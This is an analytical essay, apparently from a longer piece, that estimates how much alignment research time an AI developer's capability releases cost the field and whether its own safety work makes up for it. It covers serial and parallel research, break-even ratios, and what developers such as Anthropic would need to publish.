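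The break-even point for efforts to delay AI looks easy to reach. In a field of N alignment researchers, someone who spends a year trying to delay AI has to delay it by only 1/N of a year to match a year of ordinary research. That is 29 hours for a field of 300, roughly the field's size in 2022, and a little over four hours for a field of 2,000.

One reader replied that far more people worked on capabilities than on alignment, perhaps 30,000 against 300. Someone who cancels out the work of one average capabilities researcher for a year delays AI by 1/30,000 of a year, or about 18 minutes. That delay gives 300 alignment researchers a combined 0.01 researcher-years of extra time. The same person could have contributed a hundred times as much by spending the year on alignment research. With 2,000 alignment researchers, the figure falls to 15 times as much, so doing the research is still better.

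This reply is right about average people, but some decisions matter much more than an average researcher's work. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that 80% of the value of buying time lay in identifying which particular people had to make which decisions. Acceleration also depends mostly on particular people's decisions. The decision to release ChatGPT may have taken weeks away from alignment research, whereas adding one more engineer to a large AI company takes away almost no time.

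Extra time also helps only if people use it well, and researchers who are buying time aren't doing research. Suppose the share of the field doing research falls from 80% to 50% as people switch to buying time. If everyone is equally productive, the field needs 60% more time to do the same work, so a deadline five years away would have to be delayed by three years. If the people who switch were doing only a tenth of the useful research, a delay of just under seven months is enough. The case for buying time therefore depends on choosing the right people to do it, and Larsen and colleagues wanted those with promising research ideas to keep pursuing them.

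Attempts to buy time can also backfire. Habryka considered buying time one of the best things he could do with his own life, but expected most people's attempts at it to make matters worse. People who hear how powerful AI will become often want to help build it. Elon Musk, for example, worried about the dangers of AI and then co-founded OpenAI.

We can use the multiplier to assess Christiano's own work. If 2,000 people would have worked on safety during the four days he removed, the field lost 22 researcher-years. He spent about four years at OpenAI, so his time there benefited safety overall if his research was worth more than five times an average researcher's. That doesn't seem a high bar for someone who helped develop RLHF, unless RLHF turns out to be of little use for aligning much more capable systems.

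### Two weeks lost by 2,000 researchers

Now suppose that a developer's release brings the deadline two weeks closer and that 2,000 people work on safety, somewhat more than the counts for 2025. If all their work is parallel, the field loses

2,000 × 2/52 = 77 researcher-years

A developer with 120 safety researchers, about as many as Glass.ai found at Anthropic, would need nearly eight months to do that much research. The table shows how the amount changes under other assumptions, with the deadline five years away.

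| Assumption | Research needed to make up two weeks | Time for 120 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Work divides perfectly and the field stays the same size | 77 researcher-years | 8 months |
| Same, but λ = 0.5 | 154 | 15 months |
| Same, but λ = 0.2 | 391 | 3.3 years |
| Work divides perfectly and the field grows by 25% a year because of the calendar | 235 | 2 years |
| Same, and AI makes research 2.7 times as fast by the end | 634 | 5.3 years |
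| Same, and AI makes research ten times as fast by the end | 2,348 | 20 years |
| A serial step is the constraint | No amount is enough | – |

In the rows with growth, the field has about 6,100 people by the time of the lost weeks. The rows with AI also assume that the release removes two weeks from the period when AI systems do much of the research. If the release instead makes the extra researchers and the AI systems arrive two weeks earlier too, the loss falls back to 77.

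The longest times in the last column also assume that the developer does its safety research now, with today's staff and tools. If its safety team grows as fast as the rest of the field and gets the same help from AI, these effects cancel out. For parallel work that divides perfectly,

time needed to make up the loss = deadline shift / developer's share of the field's research

The 120 researchers are 6% of the field, so they need 33 weeks to make up for two weeks of the whole field's work. A developer with that share would need between 4 and 15 months to make up for the release of ChatGPT on Christiano's estimate, and between two and a half and five years on Habryka's. A developer could plausibly claim to have made up for the loss Christiano estimates, but would find it much harder to claim this for Habryka's estimate. Whether the developer has made up for the lost time may therefore depend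 on the disputed factor of three to five.

These times are based on crediting the developer with all the work its safety staff do. If half of them would otherwise have done similar work at a university or another company, the developer has added only 3% to the field and needs twice as long. Developers often point out that rivals would soon have made the same capability advances anyway. A developer that excludes those advances from its acceleration should also exclude the work its safety staff would have done elsewhere from its safety contribution.

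The developer's research must also be as useful as the work it replaces. Suppose the developer works mostly on making today's chatbots more polite, and only a fifth of its results would help align a much more capable system. If two-fifths of the rest of the field's research would help, the developer needs twice the number of researcher-years in the table. If the proportions are reversed, it needs half the number in the table.

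### "Two units for one"

Researchers whose work advances both alignment and capabilities sometimes defend it by saying that it advances alignment more, for example by two units for every unit of capabilities progress. Whether that ratio justifies the work depends on how the units are defined.

With 30,000 people in capabilities and 2,000 in safety, one more researcher-year of average capabilities work takes about 0.07 researcher-years from the safety field. A developer that did one researcher-year of safety work for each one of capabilities work would therefore add far more safety research than it took away. But a laboratory that makes an important discovery isn't doing average work, and it may bring the deadline forward much more than an average group of the same size would.

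Percentages are a fairer test. Suppose a developer adds 2% to the effort that goes into alignment and makes capabilities advance 1% faster. If alignment research divides perfectly, the field completes about 1% more by the deadline than it would have without the developer. At λ = 0.5, the gain and the loss cancel out. At λ = 0.2, the field completes 0.6% less. For small changes, a developer that adds R% of effort for each 1% of acceleration comes out ahead only if

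λ > 1/R

With λ between 0.2 and 0.6, the developer would therefore need a ratio between about 1.7 and 5. Two for one is enough only if λ is at least 0.5, so it fails over most of that range. The defence is stronger if the two units are results instead of effort, since results already allow for duplication, but nobody has a good way to measure alignment results as a percentage.

Soares objects to the defence even when the ratio is favourable. He thinks the people who use it are giving up serial time to get a little more parallel research, when the field is short of serial research. In his model, where theorists need 25 years, no ratio makes up for losing a year they needed.

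He doesn't object to every project that might advance capabilities. He is more positive about mathematical research into what goals and agents are, although he accepts that some of it might speed up AI. He thinks this research contributes more to the serial part of the problem, and that the people who do it are less likely to publish record-breaking AI systems. His exception applies to very few developers, because companies that build large AI models mostly do empirical research.

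The best answer to Soares is to ask how much harm the lost time does. A reader of his *a note about differential technological development* asked this, pointing out that almost everything people do has some effect on when AI arrives, and that other effects, such as a change in the attitudes of the people who will build it, may matter more. He cared most about the period from when people roughly understand how to build human-level AI until strong superintelligence arrives. He guessed that each doubling of this period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future's value, and that keeping AI systems close to the limit of what is possible might help lengthen it. Another reader asked why capabilities research by safety-minded people wouldn't bring the end of the period forward as much as the beginning.

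We can put rough numbers on Soares's objection with the earlier example, in which theorists need 25 years and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 15 to 35 years from now. Losing two weeks lowers their chance of finishing in time by about 0.2 percentage points. If there is a 50% chance that alignment needs such a theory, the developer has to make up for this by reducing the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 points in the cases where it doesn't, and also has to make up for the parallel research that other people lose. If the chance is 90%, the 0.2-point reduction becomes 1.7 points.

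A reduction of 0.2 points seems possible for a company with a large and productive safety team, while 1.7 points is a lot to expect from one company's research. Soares is right that parallel research can't replace serial time, but a developer that brings the deadline forward by two weeks may still reduce the overall risk if it has good reason to doubt that a long chain of theory is necessary. This argument is much weaker for a developer that brings the deadline forward by six months, because it would have to reduce the risk 13 times as much.

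The people who weigh lost time against safety gains may also be biased. The *Don't accelerate* reply notes that capabilities work brings money, published papers and prestige, so people look harder for arguments in its favour than for arguments against it. One company can also go ahead without the others' agreement, so the most optimistic company decides. The reply therefore calls for overwhelming evidence before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment. Hardly any project could meet that standard when estimates of the time lost to a single famous release range from 1 week to 16. But these incentives are a good reason to ask developers to show how they reached their estimates.

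### What a developer would have to publish

For outsiders to check the claim, a developer would have to publish its best estimates, with ranges, of:

- how many days each major release or published method took off the deadline, after allowing for what rivals would have done
- how much of its safety research would not have happened elsewhere, and how it classified work that helps both safety and capabilities
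- how large the rest of the field will be in the lost weeks, and how much AI will be speeding up safety research by then compared with capabilities research
- which safety problems it expects to need serial work, and for how long
- how likely it is to use any lead for a pause, and who would be able to study its systems during one

Developers have published a few figures on their safety work, such as the growth in OpenAI's safety workweeks and the share of Anthropic's research computing that goes to safety. Estimates of the time lost are much harder to find.

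Anthropic came closest in its February 2026 Risk Report. The company acknowledged that it might be speeding up other developers in three ways. Those developers might train their own models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic's terms of service forbid. They might learn Anthropic's methods through leaks or by studying its models. And Anthropic's commercial success might draw investment into the industry, while its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to provide more.

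In a footnote, Anthropic listed the possible downsides of acceleration. The first was less research on systems that are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet very dangerous. That research would take place in the late months that Christiano and Bostrom value most, so Anthropic recognises the most important part of the loss. It also listed less time to improve safety practices, and less time for the rest of the world to adapt and pass laws.

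Anthropic weighed these drawbacks against some possible benefits of speed. Speed might preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It might also make people more likely to build highly advanced AI with methods similar to today's, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. Advanced AI might also arrive before computing hardware becomes as plentiful as it could be. The company described these factors as "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze" and gave no estimate in days or researcher-years.

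Anthropic nevertheless concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It argued that the direct risks from its models were low, and that staying among the leading developers let it do useful things, such as making safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy. It named several safety methods and tools that it said others now use widely. This is relevant because a tool that speeds up research by 1% across a field of 2,000 researchers adds the equivalent of 20 researcher-years each year. But Anthropic didn't estimate how much its tools had sped up anyone's research, so we can't compare that gain with the time lost.

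The company also wrote that it might have to rely more on this part of its case if the risks rose. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The company also saw signs that its models were improving faster at automated research, but it wasn't slowing development broadly.

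If Anthropic makes an estimate, it could publish it in its regular Risk Reports. The company has committed to releasing a new one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of its safety policy by the research institute GovAI. Each report is supposed to assess the total risk and the part that Anthropic adds.

Outsiders can also test the company's reasoning, as METR did when it reviewed the part of the February report on automated research. It found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended surveying more of Anthropic's staff about how they use its models, with more detailed answer options, and reporting other evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress. Similar surveys could ask safety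 researchers and capabilities researchers separately how much time AI saves them, which would help with one of the hardest items on the list.

No developer appears to have published an estimate of how far it has moved the deadline or how much research others lose as a result. Commercial secrecy explains only part of this. A developer would have to reveal a lot about its methods to show exactly how it speeds up its rivals, but it could publish an estimated range in weeks without revealing those methods. If a developer does 6% of the field's safety research, none of that research would have happened otherwise, and the work can be split among researchers with no loss of efficiency, then the developer increases the total safety research done before the deadline as long as it brings the deadline less than about three weeks closer for each year it operates.
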